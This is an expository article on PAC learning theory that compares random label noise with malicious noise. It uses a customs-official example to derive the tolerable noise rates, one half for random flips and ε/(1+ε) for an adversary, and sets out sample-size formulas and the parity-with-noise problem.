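# Malicious errors and random label noise: why an adversary who can alter examples lowers the error rate a learner can tolerate

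## Learning from examples that may contain errors

Random classification noise and malicious noise are two mathematical models of errors in the data from which a computer program learns to classify things. Under random classification noise, some of the labels are flipped at random. Under malicious noise, an adversary may replace some of the examples with anything. Both models come from computational learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much data and computing time a learning algorithm needs to reach a given accuracy. Researchers use them to work out how many errors an algorithm can tolerate and still reach that accuracy. Given enough data, an algorithm can tolerate random flips in almost half of its examples, but an adversary can defeat every algorithm by controlling a share of the examples about as large as the error rate allowed in the result.

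### Probably approximately correct learning

Both models build on a definition of learning that Valiant (1984) proposed for data without errors in *A Theory of the Learnable*. It is now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, illustrate it with a customs official who must learn to recognise smugglers on sight. During training, the official searches every traveller thoroughly and so finds out who is a smuggler. After a number of searches, the official settles on a rule and from then on judges by appearance alone.

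Each traveller is an instance, x. The label y is the traveller's class, 1 for a smuggler and 0 for anyone else, and the pair (x, y) is an example. In this model, an exact rule called the target concept, c, separates the two classes. Different kinds of traveller arrive with different frequencies, which make up the true distribution, D. The kinds that can arrive at all form the support of D. The official knows neither c nor D.

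The rest of this section uses a smaller version of the example, in which the official notes three yes/no attributes: whether the traveller is nervous, whether they have a one-way ticket and whether their luggage is heavy. The code 110 stands for a nervous traveller with a one-way ticket and light luggage. The true rule is "nervous and one-way ticket". A rule that joins conditions with "and" is called a conjunction. The official knows that the rule is some conjunction of the attributes or their opposites, but not which one.

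Valiant's paper contains an efficient method for learning conjunctions, which Servedio (2025) presents in modern form as the elimination algorithm in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*. The algorithm starts with the conjunction of all six conditions (nervous, calm, one-way, return, heavy, light), which nobody can satisfy. Each time a smuggler appears, it removes every condition that the smuggler fails. The conjunction of the remaining conditions is its output, called the hypothesis.

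The hypothesis must misjudge a traveller drawn from D with probability below ε, the accuracy parameter. The model allows some error because some kinds of traveller are so rare that the official may never meet one in training. No procedure can guarantee even this accuracy, because the travellers who arrive during training might happen to be very unrepresentative. The model therefore also has a confidence parameter δ, which caps the probability that the procedure fails. In Angluin and Laird's illustration, the official should be right at least 80 per cent of the time, and the service wants to be 98 per cent sure that one training period is enough, so ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.02.

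With honest data the number of searches follows from a short argument. A rule with error above ε agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). If there are N possible rules, the chance that any bad one survives m examples is therefore below N·e^(−εm). To push this down to δ the official needs

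m = (1/ε) · ln(N/δ)

examples. Three attributes allow 27 conjunctions, plus the impossible one with which the algorithm begins, so N = 28 and m comes to 37 searches.

The guarantee has to hold for every target concept in the class and for every distribution D. This is less demanding than it sounds because the training data and the test come from the same D, so a kind of traveller whom the official rarely meets in training is also rare in the test and adds little to the error.

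### Two ways for an example to go wrong

Learning theorists model the data source as an oracle, a routine that returns one example each time the learner calls it. The error-free oracle draws an instance x from D and returns it with its correct label, c(x). The two error models each add a coin flip that lands heads with probability η, the noise rate.

For random classification noise, which Angluin and Laird introduced, the oracle works like this:

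1. Draw an instance x from D.
2. Toss the coin.
3. On tails, return x with its correct label. On heads, return x with the opposite label.

For malicious noise the steps are:

1. Toss the coin.
2. On tails, draw x from D and return it with its correct label.
3. On heads, let the adversary return any instance with any label.

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li analyse a version of the model in which the adversary in the third step knows the target concept, the true distribution, the noise rate and the internal state of the learning algorithm, and has unlimited computing power. Its only restraint is that the coin determines which examples it can corrupt.

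*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) illustrates the coin with a run of ten examples in which heads comes up at positions 4, 5, 6 and 10. In the table below, each example in that run is a traveller. The noise rate is a probability, so at η = 0.25 a run of ten may contain four errors, or none. We also assume that calm travellers with a one-way ticket and heavy luggage (code 011) never pass through this checkpoint.

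| Position | Honest oracle | Random classification noise | Malicious noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110, label 1 | 110, label 1 | 110, label 1 |
| 2 | 000, label 0 | 000, label 0 | 000, label 0 |
| 3 | 100, label 0 | 100, label 0 | 100, label 0 |
| 4 | 101, label 0 | **101, label 1** | **100, label 1** |
| 5 | 001, label 0 | **001, label 1** | **100, label 1** |
| 6 | 110, label 1 | **110, label 0** | **100, label 1** |
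| 7 | 010, label 0 | 010, label 0 | 010, label 0 |
| 8 | 111, label 1 | 111, label 1 | 111, label 1 |
| 9 | 001, label 0 | 001, label 0 | 001, label 0 |
| 10 | 111, label 1 | **111, label 0** | **011, label 1** |

The elimination algorithm finds the exact rule from the honest column. It removes "calm", "return" and "heavy" after the first smuggler and "light" after the one at position 8, which leaves "nervous and one-way". In the random column, the innocent traveller at position 4 is falsely labelled a smuggler, so the algorithm removes "one-way". It removes "nervous" after the next innocent traveller with a false label. No conditions remain, so the official arrests everybody. The malicious column leads to the same result.

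Angluin and Laird point out that even one wrong example can leave no rule in the class that fits all the data, so an algorithm that requires a perfect fit is useless even at very low noise rates. They instead choose the rule that contradicts the fewest examples. A learner that does this is called a minimum-disagreement learner, and the method is also called empirical risk minimisation.

With only ten examples, the remedy fails in both columns. The true rule contradicts four examples in each, while "heavy luggage" contradicts only three of the random ones and "nervous" alone contradicts only two of the malicious ones. More data would solve the problem for random noise, because random flips affect every kind of traveller at the same rate and most labels for each kind stay correct. It may not help with malicious errors, because the adversary can keep sending the same nervous traveller with a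 return ticket, labelled as a smuggler, however large the sample gets.

### What counts as success

The official trains on corrupted records but is judged on real travellers. Likewise, in both models the hypothesis must have error below ε on honest examples from D, whatever the faulty oracle returned in training. Kearns and Li say explicitly that they are not asking algorithms to "fit the noise", and Diochnos repeats the point for the version with a single oracle.

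The learner can observe only how well a rule agrees with the records, so it is easy to forget that the goal is to find the true rule. If labels are flipped at random with η = 0.3, an official who knew the true rule would seem to be wrong about three travellers in ten, and a rule that matched every record would have copied every error. Angluin and Laird raise a related worry about data sent over a noisy line, where a fault may turn one instance into another. The learner then sees instances from a different distribution, D′, and a rule that does well on D′ may not be the rule anyone wanted.

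An algorithm tolerates a noise rate if it still meets its ε and δ at that rate for every target concept in the class and every D, and, under malicious noise, against every strategy of the adversary. Kearns and Li define the tolerable rate as the largest rate that some algorithm can tolerate, with no limit on running time. They define a separate rate for polynomial-time algorithms, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem size. Above the tolerable rate, every algorithm's guarantee fails for some target, distribution and adversary, but a particular algorithm may still succeed at a much higher rate on an easier distribution.

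### Benign and malicious errors

Kearns and Li compare the two models in section 2.3 of their paper. They call random misclassification benign because the example still comes from the natural environment and only its label is wrong. In the malicious model, the adversary may also alter the examples themselves. The altered examples need not follow any probability distribution, and the adversary may give substantial weight to examples that have zero probability under the true distribution. Kearns and Li conclude that these added capabilities crucially affect the error rates a learner can tolerate.

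They give the learner two oracles, one for positive examples and one for negative, and it asks for whichever kind it wants. (Without errors, this is equivalent to a single oracle for polynomial-time learning.) Under random classification noise, an official who asks to see a smuggler is sometimes shown an innocent traveller, but the innocent travellers shown are of the usual kinds and in the usual proportions. Under malicious noise, the official may be shown anyone when an error occurs. It could be the same misleading traveller every time, or one like number 10 in the table, who would never come through the real checkpoint.

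Kearns and Li chose this hostile model for consistency. Valiant's definition assumes nothing about D, and they thought it odd to demand algorithms that work for any distribution while assuming that the errors take some convenient form. Their practical cases are mostly ordinary faults, such as a teacher's occasional mistakes, faulty transmission equipment, or hardware that rarely fails but corrupts the data unpredictably when it does. The adversary represents ignorance about the errors at least as much as it represents an enemy. Angluin and Laird describe a setting that naturally suits their milder assumption, in which a reliable process selects the instances and a separate, fallible one labels them.

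The passage attributes the effect to several of the adversary's powers together: altering the instance, following no distribution, and using examples of zero probability. It leaves open whether each power matters or one causes most of the effect.

### From 1984 to 1993

In Valiant's 1984 definition, the examples contained no errors, and in its basic form they were all positive. The algorithm had to succeed with probability at least 1 − 1/h and miss at most a 1/h share of the positive examples. Later authors replaced the single parameter h with two, ε and δ.

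A year later, in *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, Valiant (1985) allowed errors in the examples, starting with the worst kind, those chosen by an adversary. According to Angluin and Laird, he showed that a modified version of his earlier algorithm could tolerate these errors if the noise rate was very low. He also suggested, in a remark quoted by Kearns and Li, that perhaps "the learning phenomenon is only feasible with very low error rates".

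Two lines of work took up Valiant's remark and reached conclusions that look opposed because they assumed different kinds of error. Angluin and Laird assumed that labels are flipped randomly and independently. They proved that a minimum-disagreement learner then succeeds at any error rate below one half for any finite class of rules, and they found a polynomial-time algorithm for one important class of logical formulas. Kearns and Li, in a conference paper of 1988 and a full version of 1993, kept Valiant's adversary and confirmed his suspicion. Angluin and Laird already cite an early form of their result, that no algorithm can succeed once the malicious error rate reaches ε. Valiant's pessimism was therefore justified for the errors he had in mind, but it doesn't carry over to more predictable ones. Kearns and Li also saw an encouraging side to their result, which is that anyone who can keep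 the error rate small enough can compensate for errors of any kind.

For random classification noise, the limit on the tolerable rate is one half, whatever the accuracy demanded. For malicious noise, no algorithm can tolerate a rate of ε/(1 + ε) or more, however much data and computing time it has, as long as the class contains two rules that agree on one instance and disagree on another. Servedio gives the malicious limit as 2ε/(1 + 2ε), nearly twice as high, but Kearns and Li's first theorem gives ε/(1 + ε), which Diochnos proves again for a single oracle. The next two sections derive both limits with short calculations.

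For the customs official, with ε = 0.2, malicious errors must stay below one example in six. If the official may be wrong about only one traveller in a hundred, malicious errors must stay below about one per cent of the training data. The official could still reach that accuracy with 49 per cent of the labels flipped at random, but training would take much longer.

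## How to calculate the tolerable rate of random label noise

The customs official can learn from records with almost half of the labels flipped because random flips affect good and bad rules in a predictable way. Take a hypothesis with true error r, which means that it misjudges a share r of real travellers. It can contradict a noisy record in two ways:

- The hypothesis is wrong about the traveller and the label is right. This has probability (1 − η)r.
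- The hypothesis is right about the traveller and the label is wrong. This has probability η(1 − r).

If the hypothesis and the label are both wrong, they agree, because there are only two classes. The rate at which the hypothesis disagrees with the noisy data is therefore

(1 − η)r + η(1 − r) = η + (1 − 2η)r.

The true rule has r = 0, so it contradicts a share η of the records. Every other rule contradicts at least as many. The next table gives the disagreement rates for four hypotheses.

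| True error r | η = 0 | η = 0.2 | η = 0.4 | η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Random label noise at rate η multiplies the gaps between the hypotheses' disagreement rates by 1 − 2η, so their order stays the same as long as η is below one half. A minimum-disagreement learner depends only on this order, so with enough data it still finds a good hypothesis. Diochnos points out that this holds even if no hypothesis in the class is perfect, because the best one still has the lowest disagreement rate.

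The order stays the same because the coin toss does not depend on the traveller. Angluin and Laird give an example of what happens when it does. In customs terms, suppose that only two kinds of traveller pass a checkpoint, both of them smugglers. The rare kind makes up 10 per cent of the traffic and is mislabelled 60 per cent of the time, while the common kind is mislabelled 48 per cent of the time. The true rule, "arrest everybody", contradicts 49.2 per cent of the records, but a rule that lets the rare kind through contradicts only 47.2 per cent. The learner would choose the second rule however much data it had, even though fewer than half of the labels are wrong overall.

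Changes in the noise rate over time do less harm. Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, considers a source that works perfectly for long periods and then mislabels a whole run of examples. He shows that if the sequence of noise rates is fixed before any examples are drawn, and the average rate stays below one half, the learner can shuffle the examples and treat the errors almost as if they had occurred at a constant rate.

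### How many examples are enough

The learner can only estimate the disagreement rates by counting disagreements in a sample of m examples, so a bad hypothesis might do well in the sample by luck. The sample must be large enough to make this unlikely.

A hypothesis is bad if its true error is ε or more. By the identity above, a bad hypothesis has a disagreement rate of at least η + ε(1 − 2η), while the target concept has a rate of η, so the gap between them is at least ε(1 − 2η). If every hypothesis's observed disagreement rate differs from its true rate by less than half this gap, every bad hypothesis has a higher observed rate than the target concept, and the learner chooses a hypothesis with error below ε.

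Let H be the class of hypotheses and |H| the number of hypotheses in it. The sample size follows in three steps:

1. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent observations is likely to stray from its expected value. For one hypothesis, it puts the probability of an error of half the gap or more at no more than 2·e^(−mε²(1 − 2η)²/2).
2. The probability that this happens to at least one hypothesis is at most |H| times as large.
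3. Setting that product equal to δ and solving for m gives

m = 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²).

Suppose that the official notes twenty attributes and that the rule is a conjunction of some of them, without opposites. There are then 2^20 hypotheses, or about a million. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives these sample sizes:

| Noise rate η | Smallest gap, ε(1 − 2η) | Sufficient number of examples |
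|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 3,500 |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 9,800 |
| 0.4 | 0.02 | 88,000 |
| 0.45 | 0.01 | 351,000 |
| 0.49 | 0.002 | 8.8 million |

The guarantee is the same in every row: an error below 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. Random noise increases the number of examples the learner needs to reach that accuracy.

The number of records needed rises steeply as η approaches one half, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. At η = 0.45, a hundred records of the same kind of traveller contain 55 correct labels on average, but chance typically moves that number by about five. The official needs many more records to distinguish this small majority of correct labels from chance, and halving its margin over one half would quadruple the number needed.

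These sample sizes are sufficient, but a learner may need far fewer. For error-free data, the argument in the previous section gives (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ), which is 169 examples here, compared with 3,500 in the first row of the table. The gap arises because one contradiction rules out a hypothesis if the data is error-free, whereas the proof for noisy data requires estimating every disagreement rate to within a small margin. Angluin and Laird report that Laird later found a better bound for noisy data, which grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

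Anyone with a fixed amount of data can use the formula in reverse. Solved for the noise rate, it guarantees success up to

η = ½ · (1 − √(2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (mε²))).

For the same million hypotheses, 20,000 examples are enough for a noise rate of 0.29, and a million examples are enough for 0.47.

### Why the limit is one half

When η = 0.5, the factor 1 − 2η is zero and no sample is large enough, because each label is a fair coin toss unrelated to the traveller. When η is below 0.5, the factor is positive, so for every ε, some finite sample is enough. The tolerable rate of random noise is therefore one half, whatever accuracy the official needs.

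When the noise rate is above one half, the labels carry information again, but that information is ambiguous. Records of a rule with 70 per cent of the labels flipped look exactly like records of the opposite rule with 30 per cent flipped. If the class contains both rules, no learner can determine which one is true. Angluin and Laird note that a learner might be able to identify the true rule in a class that lacks the opposite rules, but they do not pursue that case.

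A minimum-disagreement learner does not use η when it counts contradictions. It needs to know something about η only to decide how many examples to collect. Angluin and Laird therefore give the learner an upper bound, η_b, which lies between the true noise rate and one half, and put it in place of η in the formula. A loose bound is safe but wasteful. If the true rate is 0.2 and the official knows only that it is at most 0.4, the formula gives 88,000 examples when 9,800 would have been enough. (The learner can also estimate a bound from the data.)

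The formula applies only to finite classes, but many useful classes are infinite. For example, the class of rules of the form "arrest anyone whose luggage weighs more than t" is infinite because t can be any number. For such classes, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension takes the place of ln|H|. It is the largest number of instances that the class can label in every possible way. The luggage class has VC dimension 1 because its rules can give a single suitcase either label, but no rule can label the lighter of two suitcases "arrest" and the heavier one "release".

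When the VC dimension replaces ln|H| and some logarithmic factors in the accuracy are added, the sample size still grows with 1/(1 − 2η_b)². According to Angluin and Laird, a class is learnable from noisy labels exactly when its VC dimension is finite, which is also the condition for honest labels. Random noise at a rate below one half therefore never makes a learnable class unlearnable if computing time is unlimited.

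### Enough data does not mean enough time

If the official notes a thousand attributes instead of twenty, the number of possible conjunctions rises from 2^20 to 2^1000, which has 302 digits. The sample size grows only with the logarithm of this number, so at η = 0.2 it rises from 9,800 to about 387,000, which is still manageable. But checking each conjunction against the data is impossible.

For some classes, there is a quicker way to find the rule with the fewest contradictions. Diochnos gives the example of rules that depend only on how many attributes a traveller has, not on which ones. The learner groups the records by that number and takes the majority label in each group, which requires only one pass through the data.

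Conjunctions have no such shortcut, as Angluin and Laird prove by turning a well-known hard problem into a data set. The problem is to find the smallest set of points that touches every line in a network of n points, some of them joined by lines. The data set has one attribute for each point. It contains one positive example for each point, which lacks only that point's attribute, and n + 1 copies of a negative example for each line, which lacks only the attributes of the line's two end points.

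A conjunction that includes neither end of a line contradicts all n + 1 copies, which is worse than contradicting every positive example. The best conjunction therefore includes at least one end of every line. Each attribute it includes adds one contradiction, so its attributes are the smallest set of points that touches every line. Finding that set is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

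This result rules out only one method of learning conjunctions. The official needs a rule with error below ε, which need not be the rule with the fewest contradictions in the sample. Angluin and Laird's polynomial-time algorithm tests each possible condition separately instead of searching through whole formulas.

### Learning from averages

Kearns turned the idea of testing conditions separately into a general method. An algorithm that uses only averages over many examples is much less fragile than the elimination algorithm, which permanently discards a condition because of one example. Kearns defines a model in which the learner makes statistical queries instead of seeing individual examples. In each query, the learner asks for the probability that a random, correctly labelled example has some property, and the answer may be off by a small tolerance τ. For an efficient algorithm, the number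 of queries and 1/τ must grow only polynomially, and each property must be quick to check.

*Learning in the Presence of Noise*, a chapter of Kearns and Vazirani's textbook on learning theory, shows how to learn conjunctions this way. With n attributes there are 2n conditions, counting opposites. For each condition the learner estimates two probabilities:

- the probability that a traveller fails the condition
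- the probability that a traveller fails the condition and is a smuggler

The learner keeps a condition if travellers fail it with probability at least ε/8n and smugglers fail it with probability below ε/8n. Two kinds of mistake can each add at most ε/8n to the error per condition: leaving out a true condition that travellers hardly ever fail, and keeping a false condition that smugglers hardly ever fail. Over all 2n conditions, each kind adds at most ε/4. The total is at most ε/2, which leaves room for inaccurate estimates.

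The queries are about correct labels, but the official has only noisy ones. The official can still answer the queries by using the identity from the start of this section. Suppose that all eight kinds of traveller in the three-attribute example are equally common, the true rule is "nervous and one-way ticket", and η = 0.2. The official wants to know whether "nervous" and "heavy luggage" belong in the rule.

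| | Calm travellers | Travellers with light luggage |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all travellers | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of the group with the label "smuggler" in the noisy records | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Corrected share | (0.20 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0 | (0.35 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.25 |
| Answer to the query | 0 | 0.125 |

No calm traveller is a smuggler, so the official keeps "nervous". An eighth of all travellers are smugglers with light luggage, so the official drops "heavy luggage".

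The same correction works for any query. The learner first separates the instances for which the label affects the answer from those for which it does not. Flips make no difference to the second group. In the first group, a flip always reverses the answer, so if the property truly holds for a share p of the group, it holds for a share q = η + (1 − 2η)p in the noisy data. The learner measures q and calculates

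p = (q − η)/(1 − 2η).

Dividing by 1 − 2η also magnifies any error in the estimate of q, so the learner again needs about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many examples.

The correction requires a value for η, but the learner may know only an upper bound. Kearns's solution runs the whole algorithm once for each of many closely spaced guesses. One guess must be close to η, and the run that uses it produces a good hypothesis. The learner then picks the hypothesis that contradicts the fewest noisy examples, which works because random label noise preserves the ranking of hypotheses by error rate.

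Kearns concludes that any class that is efficiently learnable from statistical queries is efficiently learnable under random classification noise at any rate below one half. The theorem covers almost every class then known to be efficiently learnable from honest data, including conjunctions and multidimensional rectangles. For these classes, the tolerable rate is one half even for polynomial-time algorithms.

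### The exception: parity functions

Parity functions are the important exception. A parity function labels an instance 1 if an odd number of the attributes in a hidden subset are present. If the hidden subset is "nervous" and "heavy luggage", the smugglers are the travellers with exactly one of the two.

Parity functions are easy to learn when every label is correct. Each example gives a linear equation modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, and the unknowns are which attributes belong to the hidden subset. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, finds the subset from roughly as many examples as there are attributes.

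Statistical queries cannot replace this method. Any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of possible instances, so a learner with nearly the right subset gets the same averages as one with a completely wrong subset. Kearns proves, without relying on any unproven assumption, that if all instances are equally likely, the answer to any fixed query is almost the same for nearly every parity function with n attributes. The variance of the answer across these functions is at most 1/2^(n+2). For a thousand attributes, the answers typically differ by less than 10^(−150), which is far smaller than any practical tolerance.

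Gaussian elimination itself breaks down under noise because it adds many equations together, and their errors accumulate. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2003), in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, calculate that the sum of s noisy labels is correct with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2η)^s.

At η = 0.2, one label is correct with probability 0.8, a sum of two labels with probability 0.68, and a sum of ten with probability 0.503. Elimination with a thousand attributes may add hundreds of labels, and the result is then correct with probability very close to 0.5.

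At very low noise rates, the learner can keep drawing new batches of examples until one contains no errors. For a thousand attributes and η = 0.001, about 37 per cent of batches of a thousand examples are free of errors. At η = 0.2, the proportion is about one in 10^97.

The difficulty is the computing time. There are 2^1000 parity functions with a thousand attributes, as many as the conjunctions above, so the same 387,000 examples are enough at η = 0.2. A minimum-disagreement learner would succeed if it could search through all the functions.

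Blum and colleagues found an algorithm that is faster than trying every function. It divides the attributes into blocks and groups examples that are identical in one block. Adding two examples from the same group cancels that block. After it has cancelled all blocks but one, some of the remaining sums contain a single attribute, and their labels indicate whether that attribute is in the hidden subset. Each sum combines only about √n examples, so its label is right slightly more often than wrong, and a majority vote over many such sums gives the answer.

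The algorithm's running time and the number of examples it needs are both 2^(O(n/log n)), which is only slightly better than exponential. It runs in polynomial time if the hidden subset lies within a known set of no more than about log n · log log n attributes. No algorithm that uses only statistical queries can learn even this smaller class efficiently, so a class can be efficiently learnable under noise without being efficiently learnable from statistical queries.

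Lyubashevsky later reduced the number of examples to just over n, but the algorithm takes longer to run, 2^(O(n/log log n)). *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (Kothari, Lin and Manohar, 2026) reports that these two algorithms are still the best known after more than twenty years. Cryptographers call the problem learning parity with noise, and they are confident enough in its difficulty to base encryption and message authentication schemes on it.

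Nobody has proved that the problem is hard, however. One way to support the belief that it is hard is a reduction, a proof that a fast algorithm for random cases would also solve the hardest cases of some other difficult problem. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (2026) describes the known reductions as falling well short of what public-key encryption needs. According to *Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN* (2026), they do not rule out algorithms only a little slower than polynomial time, even at a constant noise rate. For parity functions, the tolerable rate is one half for a learner with unlimited computing time, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that tolerates any constant noise rate above zero.

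## How to calculate the limit on malicious errors

With unlimited data and computing time, the official can tolerate random label flips at any rate below one half. The limit for malicious errors is much lower, because an adversary can make two different rules produce the same records. Kearns and Li generalized this idea into a proof technique they call the method of induced distributions. It starts with two or more concepts, each of which would be a bad hypothesis if one of the others were true. The proof then gives each concept an adversary, chosen so that the examples have the same distribution whichever concept is the target. A learner who sees only this induced distribution can do no better than guess the target.

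### Two rules, one set of records

Kearns and Li prove their limit with separate oracles for positive and negative examples. Diochnos gives a simpler proof with a single oracle, which works as follows at the customs checkpoint. Suppose the official has narrowed the choice to two rules:

- c₁: arrest nervous travellers with a one-way ticket.
- c₂: arrest nervous travellers with a one-way ticket and heavy luggage.

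Only two kinds of traveller pass this checkpoint, and both are nervous and have a one-way ticket. Travellers of kind u (code 111) have heavy luggage, so both rules arrest them. Travellers of kind v (code 110) have light luggage, so c₁ arrests them and c₂ lets them through. Kind v makes up a share ε of the traffic, and kind u makes up the rest:

D(u) = 1 − ε and D(v) = ε.

The official has to judge both kinds correctly, because in this model the error must be below ε. A rule that is wrong only about v has an error of exactly ε, and a rule that is wrong about u has a larger error, since ε is less than one half.

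The adversary's strategy is to return v with the wrong label every time the coin lands heads. If c₁ is true, the adversary shows v as an innocent traveller, and if c₂ is true, it shows v as a smuggler. The official then receives three kinds of record:

| Record | Probability |
|---|---|
| u, label 1 | (1 − η)(1 − ε) |
| v, correct label | (1 − η)ε |
| v, wrong label | η |

The two labels on v are equally frequent when (1 − η)ε = η, which gives

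η = ε/(1 + ε).

At this noise rate the official sees v labelled "smuggler" exactly as often as "innocent", whichever rule is true. Let q be the probability that the official's learning procedure produces a rule that labels v "smuggler". This probability depends only on the distribution of the records, so it is the same whether c₁ or c₂ is true. The procedure succeeds with probability at most q if c₁ is true and at most 1 − q if c₂ is true. These two success probabilities add up to at most one, so the procedure cannot succeed with 95 per cent probability in both cases.

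With more records, the official would only see more precisely that the labels on v split evenly. Even if the official knew ε, η, D, the adversary's whole strategy, and that the answer is either c₁ or c₂, they could not tell from the records which one it is.

The adversary does best when v has a share of exactly ε. If v were rarer, the official could misjudge every such traveller and still meet the target. If v had a larger share p, the adversary would need a noise rate of p/(1 + p) to balance the labels, which is higher than ε/(1 + ε).

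### Noise rates above the limit

An adversary with more opportunities could give itself away by using them all. Suppose that ε = 0.1, so the limit is 1/11, or about 0.0909, and that η = 0.2. If the adversary used every opportunity, v would have the wrong label in 20 per cent of all records and the correct label in only 8 per cent. An official who knew the strategy could then choose the rarer label.

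The adversary prevents this by using only some of its opportunities. At each one, it returns an honest example with probability 6/11. It then corrupts 0.2 × 5/11 = 1/11 of the records, and the labels on v balance again. The same method works at any rate above the limit, so a higher rate never makes the official's task easier.

### Random flips at the same rate

The next table compares this adversary with random label noise for ε = 0.1. The figures are the average numbers in 1,100 records.

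| | u, correct label | u, wrong label | v, correct label | v, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 990 | 0 | 110 | 0 |
| Random label noise, η = 0.0909 | 900 | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| Malicious noise, η = 0.0909 | 900 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Random label noise, η = 0.4 | 594 | 396 | 66 | 44 |

At η = 0.0909 there are 100 wrong records under either kind of noise. Random noise spreads them over both kinds of traveller in proportion to the traffic, so correct labels outnumber wrong ones ten to one for both u and v. Even at η = 0.4 the ratio is three to two, and with enough records the official can tell which label is in the majority.

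The adversary puts all 100 errors on v, where it has only 100 honest records to match. Honest records of v make up about ε of the data, so the limit is close to ε. Kearns and Li's rule of thumb is that 90 per cent accuracy requires less than about 10 per cent error in the data.

### Minimum disagreement works up to the limit

The argument so far rules out success at a malicious error rate of ε/(1 + ε) or above. Below that rate, a minimum-disagreement learner succeeds against every adversary, given enough data and computing time.

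To see why, compare the true rule with a bad hypothesis, one whose true error is ε or more. The true rule never contradicts an honest record, so its disagreement rate is at most η. The bad hypothesis contradicts at least a share ε of the honest records, which make up 1 − η of the data. Even if every corrupted record agrees with it, its disagreement rate is at least (1 − η)ε. The true rule therefore has the lower rate whenever

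η < (1 − η)ε,

and this is the same as η < ε/(1 + ε). The limit is tight.

The gap between the two disagreement rates is at least (1 − η)ε − η, which equals ε − (1 + ε)η. Malicious noise can therefore reduce the gap by slightly more than η from its noise-free value of ε. Under random label noise, the gap is ε(1 − 2η), which reaches zero only at η = 0.5.

The sample size follows from the same three steps as before, with the new gap in the denominator:

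m = 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε − (1 + ε)η)².

Hoeffding's inequality requires independent observations, but the adversary may choose each corrupted record based on earlier ones. The proof still holds because it uses only two counts that the adversary cannot influence: how often the coin lands heads, and how many uncorrupted records a given hypothesis contradicts.

For the class of about a million conjunctions from the previous section, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formulas give these figures:

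| Noise rate η | True rule contradicts at most | Bad hypothesis contradicts at least | Sufficient examples, malicious noise | Sufficient examples, random label noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.098 | 5,800 | 3,800 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.095 | 17,000 | 4,300 |
| 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.092 | 244,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.091 | 35 million | 5,200 |

At η = 0.02, the official needs about 1.5 times as many records with malicious errors as with random flips. At η = 0.09, the official needs several thousand times as many, and at η = 0.0909, no number of records is enough if the errors are malicious.

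Kearns and Li prove a cruder guarantee that is often easier to use. If η is below ε/4, the true rule contradicts less than ε/4 of the records on average, while a bad hypothesis contradicts at least 3ε/4. A threshold of ε/2 separates the two, so the learner can accept any rule that contradicts at most ε/2 of the sample without looking for the best one. It also doesn't need to know η, as long as η is below ε/4.

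Their proof shows that

m = (24/ε) · ln(2|H|/δ)

examples are enough. This grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε² because they use Chernoff bounds, which are sharper than Hoeffding's inequality when the events being counted are rare. For ε = 0.1 it comes to 4,200 examples, compared with 6,700 from the general formula at η = 0.025. For ε = 0.01 and η = 0.0025 the difference is much larger, 42,000 against 628,000. The drawback is that the guarantee stops at about a quarter of the noise rate that is possible in principle.

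### Sample sizes near the limit

The 35 million examples in the table are sufficient, but the proof behind that number overestimates how many a learner needs near the limit. In the example of u and v, with ε = 0.1 and η = 0.09, the correct label on v now appears in 9.1 per cent of all records and the wrong one in 9 per cent. In 100,000 records, the correct label leads by 100 on average, but chance typically moves that lead by about 135, so the official could easily pick the wrong label. In a million records, the lead averages 1,000 and chance typically moves it by about 425, so the official would be right about 99 times in 100.

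Let Δ = ε/(1 + ε) − η be the distance from the limit. The lead of the correct label grows in proportion to mΔ, while the chance variation grows with the square root of the number of records of v, which is proportional to √(εm). The lead therefore exceeds the chance variation once m reaches ε/Δ², up to a constant factor.

*Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that every learner needs at least this many examples, plus a further term for the size of the class. For a class of VC dimension d, the requirement is of the order of

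ε/Δ² + d/Δ.

The paper also gives an algorithm that needs no more than this, apart from logarithmic factors, for the class of all subsets of d elements. In the customs example, there are d kinds of traveller, and any combination of them may be the smugglers.

The same paper shows that choosing the rule with the fewest contradictions, a strategy called minimum disagreement, needs at least on the order of dε/Δ² examples when Δ is much smaller than ε. For twenty kinds of traveller, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.09, and ignoring constant factors, minimum disagreement needs about 2.4 million examples, while the better algorithm needs about 143,000. Both can tolerate noise rates up to the same limit, but minimum disagreement needs far more examples when the noise rate is close to it.

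Minimum disagreement has no comparable weakness under random label noise. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* shows that in that setting it needs on the order of d/(εΔ²) examples, up to logarithmic factors, where Δ is here the gap between the noise rate and one half. It also shows that a much smaller bound is impossible.

### Hypotheses that toss a coin

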